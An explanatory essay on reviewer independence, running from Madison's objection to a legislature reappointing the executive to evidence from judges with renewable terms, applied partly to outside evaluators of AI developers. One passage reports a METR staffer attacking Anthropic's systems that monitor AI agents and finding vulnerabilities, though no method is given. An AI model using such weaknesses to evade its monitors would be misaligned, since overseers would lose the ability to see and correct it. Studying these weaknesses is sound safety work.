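# Can a reviewer dependent on the entity it reviews provide effective oversight?

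## What does it mean for a reviewer to depend on the body it reviews?

A reviewer is any person or body whose job is to check another, such as an auditor, a judge, a company director, a safety inspector or an organisation that tests AI models. A reviewer depends on the body it reviews when that body controls something the reviewer needs. For example, a chemical company might hire an inspector on a two-year contract. She examines its plants and publishes a report each year, and the company alone decides whether to renew her contract.

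Suppose a company decides whether to renew the contract of the inspector who reviews its plant. In her second year, she finds a corroded valve. She can report it plainly, soften the wording, or leave it out of her report and mention it to the plant manager. Nobody at the company has threatened her or offered her anything, and its managers may well be people who would renew an inspector for finding the valve. But she has to decide what to write before she can find out. She depends on the company because it controls her contract, whether or not anyone there exploits that.

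Arrangements like hers are old and common. James Madison objected to one in 1787, when the delegates drafting the US Constitution considered letting the legislature reappoint the executive. Companies have long chosen and paid the auditors who check their accounts. The newest version involves companies that train the most capable AI models. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, committed in September 2026 to letting outside evaluators work inside their laboratories with privileges close to an employee's.

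### Seven channels

Renewal is one of seven channels through which a reviewed body can hold something over its reviewer.

- Appointment: a chief executive picks the directors who will judge his performance.
- Renewal: a legislature votes on whether the president who can veto its bills gets another term.
- Removal: a minister can dismiss the prisons inspector halfway through an inquiry.
- Pay: a company that sells bonds pays the agency that rates them.
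- Access: an AI developer decides which of its models an outside tester may query.
- Permission to publish: a company can strike passages from a report on its own safety before the public sees it.
- Future jobs: a bank examiner hopes to work for the bank in a few years.

One body can hold several of these forms of control at once. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the leading AI developers largely control what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays and what becomes public, because they hold the data, logs and models that a serious test requires.

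A reviewer can also be independent in one respect and dependent in another. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) point out that one evaluator may be free to publish whatever it likes but rely on precarious resources, while another may have ample resources but face limits on its methods or findings. They studied twelve African AI evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and found that evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the computing power, data, funding or model access never reached more than partial independence. This result is partly built into the method, because their measure of independence already includes whether an evaluator can carry on without a provider's approval.

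Their rule for sorting the cases is more useful. They counted a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource, because the funder cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period, but counted free computing credits from a provider as only partly the evaluator's own. On this view, a reviewer's dependence is a matter of how freely the other side can withdraw what it provides. The chemical company could keep paying its inspector but would have much less power over her if her contract required the company to renew it unless an outside panel found misconduct.

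Dependence is a matter of discretion, but also of how much the reviewer needs the body it reviews. An inspector with forty clients can afford to lose one. Accounting rules try to address this by treating income from a single client as a threat to independence when it exceeds a benchmark, typically 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) doubt that auditors of the leading AI developers could stay under those figures, because there are so few such developers.

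Closing a single channel of dependence may achieve little. A contract can fix the reviewer's fee in advance, so that she earns the same whatever she concludes. Brundage and colleagues think every audit should work this way, but they don't think it is enough, because an auditor might still believe that future work or continued access depends on favourable findings.

### Finding, reporting, consequences

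Whether any of this undermines a review depends on what the review has to accomplish. Effective oversight requires the reviewer to find the problem and report it, and the report must then lead to action, such as somebody fixing the valve or a regulator shutting the plant.

The first two steps come from the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo's *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981). She defined audit quality as the "market assessed joint probability" that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it (quoted in Simunic and Stein, *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, 1986). *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, lists this as one of the two most cited definitions in the field. The other, from 2014, equates higher audit quality with greater assurance of high-quality financial reporting. That definition is hard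 to dispute, but it is also hard to break into parts.

DeAngelo could leave out the third step because auditors have an audience that acts on their findings. Lenders and investors read the auditor's opinion, and regulators can punish the company. A reviewer in a younger field can't assume there is one. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), which proposes placing evaluators inside AI companies, therefore also covers what should follow a finding. A named senior employee would answer for the company's response, the company would publish a follow-up report on which recommendations it intends to adopt, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the board and in some cases to a government body.

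Written as a product, with each probability conditional on the step before, the definition is:

share of problems stopped = P(find) × P(report, once found) × P(consequences, once reported)

This example uses invented numbers to compare two reviewers. An outsider with little access finds 30% of the problems and, because it is independent, reports 95% of what it finds. A dependent insider finds 80% and reports 40% of those. Half of each reviewer's reports have consequences. The outsider therefore stops 0.30 × 0.95 × 0.50, or about 14% of the problems, and the insider stops 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.50, or 16%.

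So the insider does slightly better, even though she reports only 40% of what she knows. If that rate fell to 35%, the outsider would do slightly better. Without measurements, then, it isn't obvious which reviewer to prefer, and even good measurements from one field might not settle the question in another where outsiders can see more. Rules that protect a reviewer matter because someone with the insider's access and the outsider's candour would stop 38%.

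The example treats all problems as equal, but a dependent reviewer has most reason to hold back the findings that would harm the reviewed body most. Suppose ten of every hundred problems are serious. The insider finds eight of those ten and 72 of the 90 minor ones. She could report one serious problem and 31 minor ones and still have a reporting rate of 40%. On average, she would then stop 0.5 serious problems, while the outsider, who reports serious and minor findings at the same rate, would stop about 1.4. The insider would be the worse reviewer even though she would still stop more problems in total.

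The product also counts only problems that already exist, so it leaves out a benefit that Brundage and colleagues raise: companies that expect an independent review may invest earlier in preventing problems. An insider known to be easily swayed presumably gives them less reason to do so.

Dependence does most of its harm when a reviewer decides whether to report a problem. The usual explanation for auditors' silence is that losing a client means losing the future profit from it. Simunic and Stein complained that DeAngelo's theory was vague about why money at stake should change the chance of discovering a breach. But dependence could plausibly affect discovery too. An inspector who would rather not know about a faulty valve can spend her afternoon in another part of the plant, and a company that controls access can steer her there.

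Access can also greatly help a reviewer find problems. In March 2026 one staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that this uncovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities, and they take the case as evidence that assessments from inside a developer are feasible and valuable. One short pilot supports that conclusion, but it gives no estimate of what share of the vulnerabilities METR found, so nobody can replace the invented 80% with a real number.

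### In-house, contracted and outside reviewers

Writers on AI evaluation often sort reviewers by their distance from the company. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, call in-house evaluation first-party, evaluation under contract second-party, and evaluation without a contract third-party, with grey areas between them. *FLARE-AI* (2026) uses the same scheme and argues for third-party evaluation on the grounds that many more people can take part, they examine areas that in-house staff miss, and they have no conflict of interest.

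Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, count an outside firm as a third party even when the company hires it, and deny the label "independent" only to a company's internal audit department. By that usage, the chemical company's inspector could be a third party if she runs her own firm, although Longpre and Appel would call her a second party. This difference in terminology can mislead a reader who takes "third-party evaluation" in a company's announcement to mean that the company had no hold over the evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues observe that outside evaluations of the leading AI developers typically happen because the developer opted in or commissioned and paid for them, and that the developer controls the terms in both cases.

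A reviewer without a contract can still depend on the company through other channels. A university researcher who has never taken the company's money still needs an account, which the company can close. Longpre and Appel note that a company's terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, and that a broad reading of those terms can deter researchers from looking for flaws. They also say that many researchers do not report the flaws they find, so the companies cannot fix them. This casts doubt on the outsider's 95% reporting rate in the example. The labels give only a rough idea of a reviewer's distance from the company, so judging dependence also requires looking at the seven channels.

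### Independence in fact and in appearance

Accountants have for decades distinguished two kinds of independence. The code of ethics of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2025) defines independence of mind as the state of mind in which a person reaches a conclusion free of influences that compromise professional judgement. American rules call this independence "in fact". The code defines independence in appearance as avoiding circumstances so significant that a reasonable and informed outsider would probably conclude that something had compromised the reviewer.

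The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) considers independence in appearance because an observer can generally judge an auditor's state of mind only from external facts. Its rule on auditors therefore asks whether a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor could not judge impartially. The SEC also lists specific prohibited relationships, but Munter (2022) warned in a statement for the agency that avoiding them all is necessary but not sufficient for independence.

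A reviewer's independence in fact can differ from her independence in appearance. The chemical company's inspector may report every corroded valve she sees and still look compromised to anyone who reads her contract. A reviewer with no visible tie may, after years of contact, have come to see things the company's way, which is known as capture. The IESBA code lists five threats to a reviewer's judgement: self-interest, intimidation, familiarity, advocacy of the client's position, and having to review one's own earlier work. The seven channels operate mainly through self-interest and intimidation. Familiarity can grow over time without anyone controlling the reviewer, so she could be free in all seven channels and still go easy on people she likes.

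Appearance has practical effects of its own, because a report that readers don't believe is less likely to have consequences. DeAngelo's definition allows for this by using the probability that the market assigns. If readers in the invented example knew about the insider's contract and acted on 40% of her reports instead of 50%, she would stop about 13% of the problems, fewer than the outsider, even though she was just as diligent and candid as before.

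Strict rules about appearance also have drawbacks. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts on the most capable AI systems hold shares in the companies that build them, so barring everyone with a stake could leave too few qualified auditors. They would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company under audit and require the rest of the team to disclose any they hold.

Even an independent reviewer should be accountable to someone. An inspector with a job for life, a guaranteed income, keys to every building and an unrestricted right to publish might be lazy, wrong or pursuing a grudge, and the company would have no remedy. Independence and accountability conflict if only the body under review can hold the reviewer to account, but they conflict much less if someone else does it. For example, if a state safety board decided whether to renew the inspector's appointment, she would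 still have to do the job well to keep it.

Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" for AI that could inspect reviewers' work and revoke their accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The new body could itself fall under somebody's influence, so they would give it several sources of money, let more than one government appoint and remove its board members, and fill a significant share of the seats with people from outside both the AI and auditing industries. It would still depend on others, but none of them could cut off all its funding or replace its board alone.

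## Why did Madison object to an executive whom the legislature could reappoint?

The US Constitution grew out of the Virginia Plan, a set of resolutions that Virginia's delegates brought to a convention in Philadelphia in May 1787. Under the seventh resolution, the national legislature would choose the executive, the office that became the presidency, for a fixed term. As safeguards, the text in the University of Chicago Press's *Records of the Federal Convention* barred the legislature from changing a sitting executive's pay and barred anyone from holding the office twice.

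Many delegates also wanted the executive to check the legislature, mainly through a power to reject its bills. Madison's *Debates in the Federal Convention of 1787*, the notes he took as the delegates spoke, records Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania calling control of the legislature one great object of the office. The executive would therefore review the legislature that picked him, much like the inspector picked by the chemical company.

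Roger Sherman of Connecticut disagreed with Madison. On 1 June he described the executive as merely an institution for carrying out the legislature's will, and he wanted the person holding the office to be "absolutely dependent" on that body. According to the University of Chicago Press's records, he also called an executive independent of the legislature "the very essence of tyranny". Sherman's position makes sense if the executive is the legislature's agent, because an agent should not be able to ignore his employer. Madison's objection applies only if the office exists partly to resist the legislature.

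George Mason of Virginia made the objection before Madison did. In June he argued that a ban on second terms would remove the executive's temptation to intrigue with the legislature for reappointment, and would stop the legislature from keeping an unfit man out of indulgence. Madison was slow to form a firm view. About a month before the Convention he told George Washington that he had "scarcely ventured" to form an opinion on a national executive, according to The Digital Press's *Picking the President* (2016). One delegate's notes from early June record him proposing a single seven-year term, or else tenure during good behaviour. Another delegate's notes from the next day record him opposing any ban on the grounds that impeachment could remove a bad executive. The delegates adopted the ban anyway, by seven states to two.

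### The speech of 17 July

On 17 July the delegates rejected election of the executive by the people, nine states to one, and unanimously confirmed that the national legislature would choose the executive. A delegate named Houston then moved to strike out the ban on second terms. Morris, who disliked election by the legislature, supported him, arguing that an executive with no hope of reappointment would lose his main motive for behaving well. The motion passed by six states to four, with Virginia against.

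James McClurg of Virginia responded by proposing that the executive serve "during good behaviour", as judges would, which in practice meant for life unless he committed some offence. McClurg argued that an executive who could seek reappointment from the legislature would always depend on it.

Madison started from a principle that most delegates accepted, that liberty requires different people to make the laws, carry them out and judge cases under them. He argued that separate offices can't protect liberty if the holder of one needs the favour of another. An executive who had to please the legislature to be reappointed could not be independent of it.

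Madison compared the executive to judges. The delegates had refused to let judges hold office at the legislature's pleasure, because such judges might be tempted to seek the legislature's favor, and the legislature would then in effect interpret the laws as well as make them. An executive who depended on the legislature for reappointment would likewise let it carry out its own laws. Madison cited the French political theorist Montesquieu, who warned that people with both powers may make tyrannical laws in order to execute them tyrannically.

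Madison then asked how far the analogy between the executive and judges held. An executive is responsible for more of the public's safety than a judge is, and has much more discretion. That discretion makes misconduct hard to define in advance, which was a reason against giving him a judge's tenure. But both differences also make an alliance between the executive and the legislature more dangerous than one between judges and the legislature, so the executive's independence mattered more.

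Madison's speech on McClurg's motion is poor evidence that he wanted an executive for life. In a footnote he explained that he had spoken partly to shield McClurg, a modest man for whom he had a particular regard, from the criticism the motion was likely to attract. He thought McClurg had probably made the motion only to show what it would take to keep a reappointable executive independent. Mason attacked it as a step towards hereditary monarchy, and it failed by four states to six. Madison thought even the four votes in favour meant little, since he counted no more than three or four real supporters of life tenure. The speech is better evidence that he believed the argument about reappointment, because he made it again two days later, after the motion had failed.

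Madison had some evidence, though little of it concerned executives seeking another term. He said that state executives were "little more than ciphers" and state legislatures omnipotent. Earlier the same day, in a debate about state laws, he had mentioned that Georgia's legislature appointed judges every year and that Rhode Island's had replaced judges who refused to enforce an unconstitutional law.

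The Rhode Island case fits Madison's theory imperfectly. The judges knew the legislature controlled their posts and defied it anyway. The legislature then got its way by replacing them with people Madison expected to be its "willing instruments". A reviewed body that controls appointments can therefore weaken a review without making any reviewer timid, by replacing reviewers until it finds an agreeable one.

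### A different appointer or a different tenure

On 19 July Luther Martin of Maryland moved to restore the ban on reappointment, and Madison stated his argument in its most general form. He said the executive's appointment must be "drawn from some source, or held by some tenure" that left him free to act towards the legislature as he saw fit. That allows two remedies. Someone other than the reviewed body can appoint the reviewer, in which case a renewable term does not cause the kind of harm he feared. Or the reviewed body can make the appointment, provided that it has no say afterwards, because the term is non-renewable or the post is permanent.

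Madison preferred to have someone other than the legislature appoint the executive. He doubted that a ban on second terms would be enough, since even a single appointment by the legislature might create an improper connection between it and the executive. On 25 July he argued that a candidate would intrigue with the legislature, owe his place to its dominant faction, and tend to govern in that faction's interest. A non-renewable term removes his hope of reappointment, but the faction has still chosen him for his views. The next day Madison and Washington voted against a plan for the legislature to choose the executive for a single seven-year term, and the Virginia delegation split evenly.

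On 25 July Madison considered who else could appoint the executive. He thought it obvious that national judges should not. State legislatures, he argued, were prone to pass bad laws. The national legislature existed partly to restrain them, and the executive's veto existed partly to restrain the national legislature if it did the same, so letting state legislatures choose the executive would defeat the veto's purpose. State governors were permanently in place, so candidates, their supporters and foreign diplomats could all court them. Madison took the foreign threat seriously and pointed to Poland, where foreign powers had come to control the choice of a rather weak elected king.

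That left election by the people, or by electors whom the people would choose for this one task. Electors would meet once and decide immediately, leaving little time for anyone to corrupt them. Madison liked direct election best, but he had already acknowledged an obstacle to it unrelated to independence. The Southern states would have less influence in a popular election because they let a smaller share of their people vote and the people they enslaved would not be counted. Using electors avoided this problem.

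His survey gives a fairly demanding test for a new appointer. The appointer must be formally outside the reviewed body and must not share that body's interest in a weak review. It should also be hard to court, as a group that exists only briefly is more likely to be. James Wilson of Pennsylvania had applied this last idea to the legislature on 24 July, when he suggested drawing up to fifteen of its members by lot and having them choose the executive before they separated. Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts replied that the lot might fall on unworthy men, and Wilson admitted that he had not fully worked out the idea.

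### Arguments for letting him serve again

Caleb Strong of Massachusetts thought the problem was much smaller than Madison supposed. According to Madison's notes for 24 July, Strong argued that new elections would take place before the executive sought a second term, so the executive would not depend on the same men who had first appointed him. Other delegates worried that gratitude for a past appointment would influence the executive just as hope of a future one would. Strong disagreed, and added that if gratitude were a problem, the executive would owe it to electors too.

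He seems right about gratitude, which carries no further reward. His point about elections is less convincing. An election would undo a private bargain with particular members, but new members would also want their bills to become law, and an executive who had vetoed many bills could expect them to hold it against him. His point also doesn't address selection, since an executive who already agrees with the legislature would go along with it even without gratitude or hope of reappointment.

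Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut objected to the ban on reappointment. He argued that an executive who could earn another term would be more likely to deserve one, and that eminent people would be reluctant to take an office they had to leave at a fixed date. On 25 July he proposed a compromise. The legislature would make the first appointment, but if the executive had served a full term and wanted another, electors appointed by the state legislatures would decide. The legislature could then have used its knowledge of the candidates to make the first choice, but it would have had no control over the executive's reappointment once he began vetoing its bills. The proposal failed, four states to seven. Charles Pinckney of South Carolina proposed that nobody serve more than six years in any twelve, which also failed, five to six.

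Morris opposed Pinckney's rule because an executive out of office would look ahead to the date when he could return. Or he would hope for a seat in the legislature, and so be unwilling to offend people whose goodwill he would soon need. The second objection also applies to an absolute ban on second terms, as Morris said in August. A non-renewable term prevents the reviewed body from offering a reviewer reappointment, but it may make other jobs the body can offer more attractive.

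Delegates also debated whether the legislature should be able to remove the executive. On 19 July Morris argued that an executive whom the legislature could impeach would be "no check" on it, and he proposed a two-year renewable term, popular election and no impeachment. Five days later he accepted the need for impeachment because, he said, nobody would want to keep an executive in the pay of an enemy. Rufus King of Massachusetts argued that if the legislature could impeach the executive, he already served at its pleasure, so a ban on second terms would add little independence and would exclude an experienced man.

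Gerry wanted instead to lengthen the term to ten, fifteen or twenty years, with no second term. King then proposed twenty years, the average reign of a prince, and Madison suspected he was mocking the idea of a longer term.

These proposals are easier to compare if one writes down what a veto might cost the executive personally. Nobody at the Convention put it this way, but their arguments amount to:

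cost of a veto = (fall in his chance of another term × value of that term) + (rise in his chance of removal × value of the years left)

If a veto cuts the executive's chance of reappointment from 70% to 40%, he loses three-tenths of whatever a second term is worth to him. A ban on second terms reduces that worth to zero. If someone outside the legislature appoints him, a veto hurts his chances less, and Strong thought turnover in the legislature already had this effect. Gerry's long term delays the decision on reappointment, but it makes the executive's remaining years in office worth more, so he has more to fear from a threat of impeachment. Morris's short terms bring the decision sooner but give him less to fear from impeachment.

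The objection to banning second terms is that a legislature can refuse to reappoint an executive for being idle or incompetent, as well as for vetoing a bad law, and a ban removes both penalties. Madison did not answer Ellsworth on this point in his July speeches, and he did not need to, because he favoured having someone other than the legislature appoint the executive.

### How the electoral college settled it

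The delegates went round this problem several times, and usually decided the two questions together.

| Date in 1787 | Who would choose the executive | Second term |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | National legislature | Barred, 7 states to 2 |
| 17 July | National legislature | Allowed, 6 to 4 |
| 19 July | Electors whom state legislatures appoint | Allowed; a new ban failed, 2 to 8 |
| 26 July | National legislature | Barred, 7 to 3 |
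| 6 September | Electors, with the House of Representatives in reserve | Allowed |

Only the vote of 17 July combined legislative choice with a renewable term, and the delegates agreed to reconsider it before they adjourned that day. Wilson remarked on 19 July that everybody seemed to think the legislature should not appoint the executive unless he was barred from a second term. He exaggerated, since Strong and King disagreed, but judging by the votes, he was right about the majority.

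The final version came from a committee that reported on 4 September. Each state would appoint as many electors as it had members of Congress, in whatever way its legislature directed, and the electors would choose a president for four years with no bar on another term. Sherman, who in June had wanted the executive to be absolutely dependent on the legislature, explained that the committee aimed to make him independent of it and to remove the ban on another term that went with election by the legislature. Morris added that electors voting at the same time and far apart would have little chance to conspire.

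Under the plan, if no candidate won a majority of the electors, the Senate would pick from the top five. Mason predicted that this would happen nineteen times in twenty and pointed out that a sitting president would always be among the five, so his reappointment would depend on the Senate. Wilson feared that the president would become the Senate's "Minion" because it would also approve his appointments and judge him if the House impeached him.

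On 6 September Sherman proposed giving the reserve choice to the House, with one vote for each state, and ten states of eleven agreed. The delegates also barred members of Congress and federal officeholders from serving as electors. Morris suggested that a sitting president should be able to win another term only with a majority of the electors, but the delegates did not adopt this. Mason's forecast was far too high. The House has chosen a president only twice, after the elections of 1800 and 1824, and it did not reappoint a sitting president either time.

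Congress kept the power to remove a president. The Convention needed somebody to try him, and Morris defended the choice of the Senate on the grounds that the Supreme Court might have to try him afterwards in an ordinary prosecution. Changing who appointed the president therefore dealt with the problem of reappointment but left impeachment with Congress.

### Pay, and the different case of judges

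Madison and Alexander Hamilton defended the result in *The Federalist*, a series of essays urging the states to ratify the Constitution. Hamilton's *The Federalist 68* (1788) repeats Madison's point about reappointment almost exactly. It argues that a president who needed somebody's favour to stay in office might sacrifice his duty to please them, so his reappointment should depend only on the people, acting through electors who meet once for that purpose. In *The Federalist 72*, published a week later, Hamilton argued against a ban on second terms, which he thought would weaken the president's incentives to behave well. The United States eventually adopted a milder limit, the Twenty-second Amendment, which has held presidents to two terms since 1951. The University of Louisville's *On the Presidency* contrasts Hamilton's case with that amendment.

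Hamilton supported re-election for presidents but argued in *The Federalist 78* that periodic appointments would be fatal to judges' independence "however regulated, or by whomsoever made". If he was right, changing who appoints judges can't solve the problem. His positions are consistent because he wanted presidents to care about public approval and judges to protect individual rights whether or not the public approved. A renewable term makes its holder attentive to whoever renews it, which is a reason to object if that is the body under review, but an advantage if it is someone the reviewer ought to serve.

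Even dependence on the people can be a problem for some decisions. At the Convention, Gerry had warned that voters would turn out a popularly elected executive for doing his duty, and he named two state leaders he thought had lost office this way, James Bowdoin in Massachusetts and John Sullivan in New Hampshire.

Madison's *The Federalist 51* (1788) argues that the members of each branch should have as little part as possible in appointing the members of the others, but it makes an exception for judges. One reason is that judges need unusual qualifications, so the best method of appointment is the one that finds them. The other is that a permanent post "must soon destroy all sense of dependence" on whoever conferred it. So by 1788 Madison was willing to rely on tenure alone to make an official independent of the branch that appointed him, at least when the tenure was for life, though he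 had not been willing to rely on a single seven-year term in the same way.

Neither remedy works if the legislature can stop the reviewer's salary. Madison wrote in the same essay that if executives and judges depended on the legislature for their pay, their independence in every other respect would be "merely nominal". Hamilton's version, in *The Federalist 79*, is better known: "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will". The Virginia Plan had already forbidden both increases and cuts in pay, which guarded against rewards as well as threats.

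### What the argument takes for granted

Madison assumed that officeholders want to stay in office. His opponents didn't dispute this, and on 24 July Wilson rejected the suggestion that the desire fades with age, citing a Doge of Venice who took office after turning eighty. But the force of Madison's argument depends on how strong that desire is and how much a single decision affects the chance of reappointment. Madison said only that a dependent judge "might be tempted". He didn't estimate how often such judges would give in, which researchers have since tried to measure in courts with renewable terms.

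Madison also assumed that the legislature would use its power badly. A legislature that wanted a check on itself might reappoint an executive because he was firm. Morris and Wilson drew a finer distinction than Madison, arguing that a legislature deserves trust when its members' interests match those of their constituents, and distrust when a strong private interest sets them against their constituents. On that view, the danger of reappointment depends on what the reviewed body could lose from an honest review, which may differ between a company and a legislature. Madison would probably reply that constitutions have to work for bad legislatures too. He said experience in the states had shown a tendency to draw all power into the "legislative vortex".

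An executive who is independent of the legislature may still have no reason to resist it. With a guaranteed salary and a single term, he could sign every bill just to avoid conflict. There is little about this in the July speeches, but *The Federalist 51* addresses it. Officeholders need both the means to resist encroachment and "personal motives" for doing so, and Madison hoped to supply those motives by tying each person's ambition to the powers of the office. His line "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition" concerns reviewers' motives as much as their independence. It applies better to a president, who loses power when the legislature takes it, than to an inspector, who loses nothing personally when a valve corrodes.

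Unlike most reviewers, a president need not search for what he reviews, because the legislature has to send him its bills. His veto also takes effect unless a large majority overrides it. Of the three steps in effective oversight, his independence therefore matters most for reporting. The chemical company's inspector could have the appointer Madison preferred, a judge's tenure and a guaranteed salary, and still fail if nobody would unlock the pump room.

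## Do officials decide differently when the body they judge controls their next term?

Madison argued that they would, but he had little evidence. Some has since come from a rule change at the European Court of Human Rights. The Court hears complaints against the member states of the Council of Europe, each of which has one judge on the Court. A government nominates three candidates for its seat, and the Council's Parliamentary Assembly elects one. Until 2010, judges served six-year terms and could stand again if their government renominated them. A state's own judge also sits on every panel that hears a case against it. A judge near the end of her term could therefore have to rule on whether the government that controlled her renomination had mistreated a prisoner.

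Protocol 14 to the European Convention on Human Rights replaced judges' renewable six-year terms with a single nine-year term. It took effect on 1 June 2010, years later than planned, because Russia alone had refused to ratify it. Sitting judges in their first term had it extended to nine years in total, the others got two extra years, and none could stand again.

In *(Non)Renewable Terms and Judicial Independence in the European Court of Human Rights*, Stiansen (2021) used the reform to test whether the hope of another term had influenced judges. Judges' tendency to favour the states that had nominated them fell significantly once they could no longer be reappointed. An earlier conference paper by Stiansen, *Institutional Reform and Judicial Behaviour in the European Court of Human Rights*, reports a preliminary version of this result for judges who were on the Court when the rule changed.

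### Why a change within one court is better evidence

Judges on the International Court of Justice follow the preferences of the states that appoint them, according to a 2005 study by Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo cited in Hermansen and Naurin's *Shaping the Bench* (2023). Hope of reappointment could explain this, but so could governments choosing people who already agree with them. Comparing a court that has renewable terms with one that doesn't is little better at separating the two explanations, because the courts also differ in their law, their cases and the kind of people who want to serve on them.

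Some invented numbers show what the Strasbourg reform adds. Suppose judges vote for their own government in 60% of cases, while their colleagues on the same panels vote for it in 45%. The gap of 15 points has two possible sources:

gap under renewable terms = effect of selection + effect of hoping for renewal

gap under non-renewable terms, same judges = effect of selection

If the gap falls from 15 points to 6 after the reform, hope of renewal accounted for the 9-point drop. Selection can't explain the drop, because the officials and the governments that chose them were the same before and after.

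Another change in 2010 could undermine this reasoning. Protocol 14 also gave the Court new ways to filter out weak complaints, so the cases that reached full panels afterwards may have been stronger. Comparing a judge with colleagues who heard the same case removes much of that problem. The protocol's timing also helps, because it depended on a decision in Moscow and not on anything the judges had done.

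Votes are also a crude measure, because a government sometimes deserves to win. Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy (2023), in *Judicial independence and impartiality*, therefore studied the arguments in the separate opinions that judges can attach to a judgment. After the reform, judges wrote more of these opinions, and more of the opinions criticised the judge's own state while fewer defended it. Judges on non-renewable terms were also more likely to treat a violation as part of a systemic problem and to advise their states on how to implement a judgment. Judges' votes and opinions thus both changed in the direction Madison would have predicted.

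The effect on the Court's judgments was probably smaller than the effect on individual votes. Seven judges hear an ordinary case, so one judge's loyalty to her government seldom decides it. The chemical company's inspector, by contrast, has no colleagues who could outvote her. Hermansen and Naurin also note that Strasbourg judges differed widely in their deference to their home states before the reform.

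Hermansen and Naurin studied the European Union's Court of Justice, whose judges serve six-year terms that their governments can renew. The Court issues each judgment as a single text and keeps its judges' votes secret, so a government cannot easily punish a judge for a particular vote. Across all 248 potential reappointments between 1952 and 2020, they found that a judge's chance of another term still fell significantly when a new government was further from the old one in ideology. Keeping votes secret doesn't stop a government from replacing a judge based on a guess about her views.

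### American judges whom governments reappoint

In Virginia, South Carolina and Vermont, the legislature decides whether a state supreme court justice gets another term. In several other states, the governor decides. These courts regularly hear cases in which the state government is a party, so the body that decides on a judge's next term can also be a litigant in her court.

*Are Appointed Judges Strategic Too?* (Shepherd 2009) examined nearly every state supreme court decision from 1995 to 1998, covering more than 28,000 cases and more than 470 justices. For civil cases, Shepherd estimated how likely a judge was to vote for the government under each method of keeping office. She controlled for the judge's ideology and years on the court, the subject of the case, the type of opponent and the state's political leaning. She compared the other methods with yes-or-no public votes in which the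 judge has no rival. Judges who face these votes are fairly safe, since voters in ten states removed only 52 of 4,588 between 1964 and 1998.

Judges who needed the legislature's approval for another term voted more often for litigants from the legislature, the executive and the judicial branch. Those who needed the governor's approval voted more often for litigants from the executive. Shepherd describes the differences as "not large", but they were consistent and statistically significant.

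States rarely changed their rules during those four years, so she could not separate the effect of a rule from other lasting features of the states that had it, a problem the Strasbourg study avoids. Only three states use legislative reappointment, and their judges might lean towards the government for some other reason.

Two further findings make that less likely. Judges favoured government litigants more as their reappointment approached, whereas the effect of a fixed feature of a state would not grow as a judge's term ran out. Where governors decided on reappointment, the favouritism also disappeared among judges in their last term before mandatory retirement. *Legislative Power Shapes State Supreme Court Justice Voting* summarises a study of the three legislative states, which similarly found that minority-party justices who could still win another term voted closer to the legislature's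 preferences than those who could not.

Shepherd found only weak evidence that judges facing reappointment were less willing to strike down state laws. She suggests that courts reluctant to overturn a law may decline to hear the challenge, which would not show up in a count of votes. Paul Brace, Laura Langer and Melinda Gann Hall had already found that judges dependent on a governor or legislature were less likely to hear abortion cases.

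Shepherd's companion study of the same decisions, *The Influence of Retention Politics on Judges' Voting* (2009), found that judges whose retention depended on Republicans tended to vote in line with Republican policy, while those who depended on Democrats voted more liberally. Judges' votes also shifted when the political preferences of the people deciding retention changed, which is hard to explain if those people had simply picked like-minded judges. Judges with permanent posts did not respond to the same pressure.

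### When voters control the next term

Most American state judges answer to voters, and the best-known studies of judicial incentives are about them. Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon, in *Accountability and Coercion* (2004), studied 22,095 criminal sentences from Pennsylvania in the 1990s. Trial judges there must win a yes-or-no vote every ten years to stay in office. Huber and Gordon reasoned that voters know little about judges but are more likely to hear about a sentence that was too light than one that was too heavy. Judges gave harsher sentences as the vote approached. Huber and Gordon attributed at least 1,818 to 2,705 years of imprisonment to this effect, roughly 30 to 45 days per sentence in the sample.

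In *Crime, Punishment, and Politics* (2013), Carlos Berdejó and Noam Yuchtman found a similar cycle in Washington State. Sentences for serious crimes were about 10% longer at the end of a judge's electoral cycle than at the beginning. Judges also exceeded the state's sentencing guideline range about 50% more often, which accounted for much of the increase in sentence length.

The effects in the Pennsylvania and Washington studies are large enough to matter to a defendant, and they support Madison's assumption that officials care about keeping their posts. But elections push judges towards the public rather than the body under review, so the studies do not test his objection. Evidence that renewal by the reviewed body changes decisions has to come from Strasbourg and from the states where governments reappoint judges.

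Canes-Wrone, Clark and Park argue in *Judicial Independence and Retention Elections* that even elections without a rival candidate push judges to follow public opinion on highly charged issues, sometimes as strongly as contested elections do. This complicates Shepherd's use of judges who face such elections as an independent benchmark, but it matters less for the civil disputes she studied, most of which the public probably ignored.

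Harvey and Yntiso (2021), in *Judicial Accountability and Racial Disparity in Criminal Appeals*, report that earlier studies generally found that elections affect judges' votes in criminal cases more than reappointment does. They object that judges under different systems may also receive different cases. They therefore studied New York's intermediate appeals courts, where the same justice can face both voters and the governor, so they could compare a justice's votes under one kind of pressure with her votes under the other.

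The earlier pattern doesn't necessarily mean that reappointment is harmless. A governor has little reason to care about the sentence in one burglary, but may care a lot about a lawsuit against a state agency. Shepherd argues that a judge will probably yield most in the cases that matter most to whoever controls her next term. Studies of whether dependence causes harm should therefore look at the cases most important to the reviewed body, because an average over all its cases may hide the effect.

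### Dismissal before the term ends

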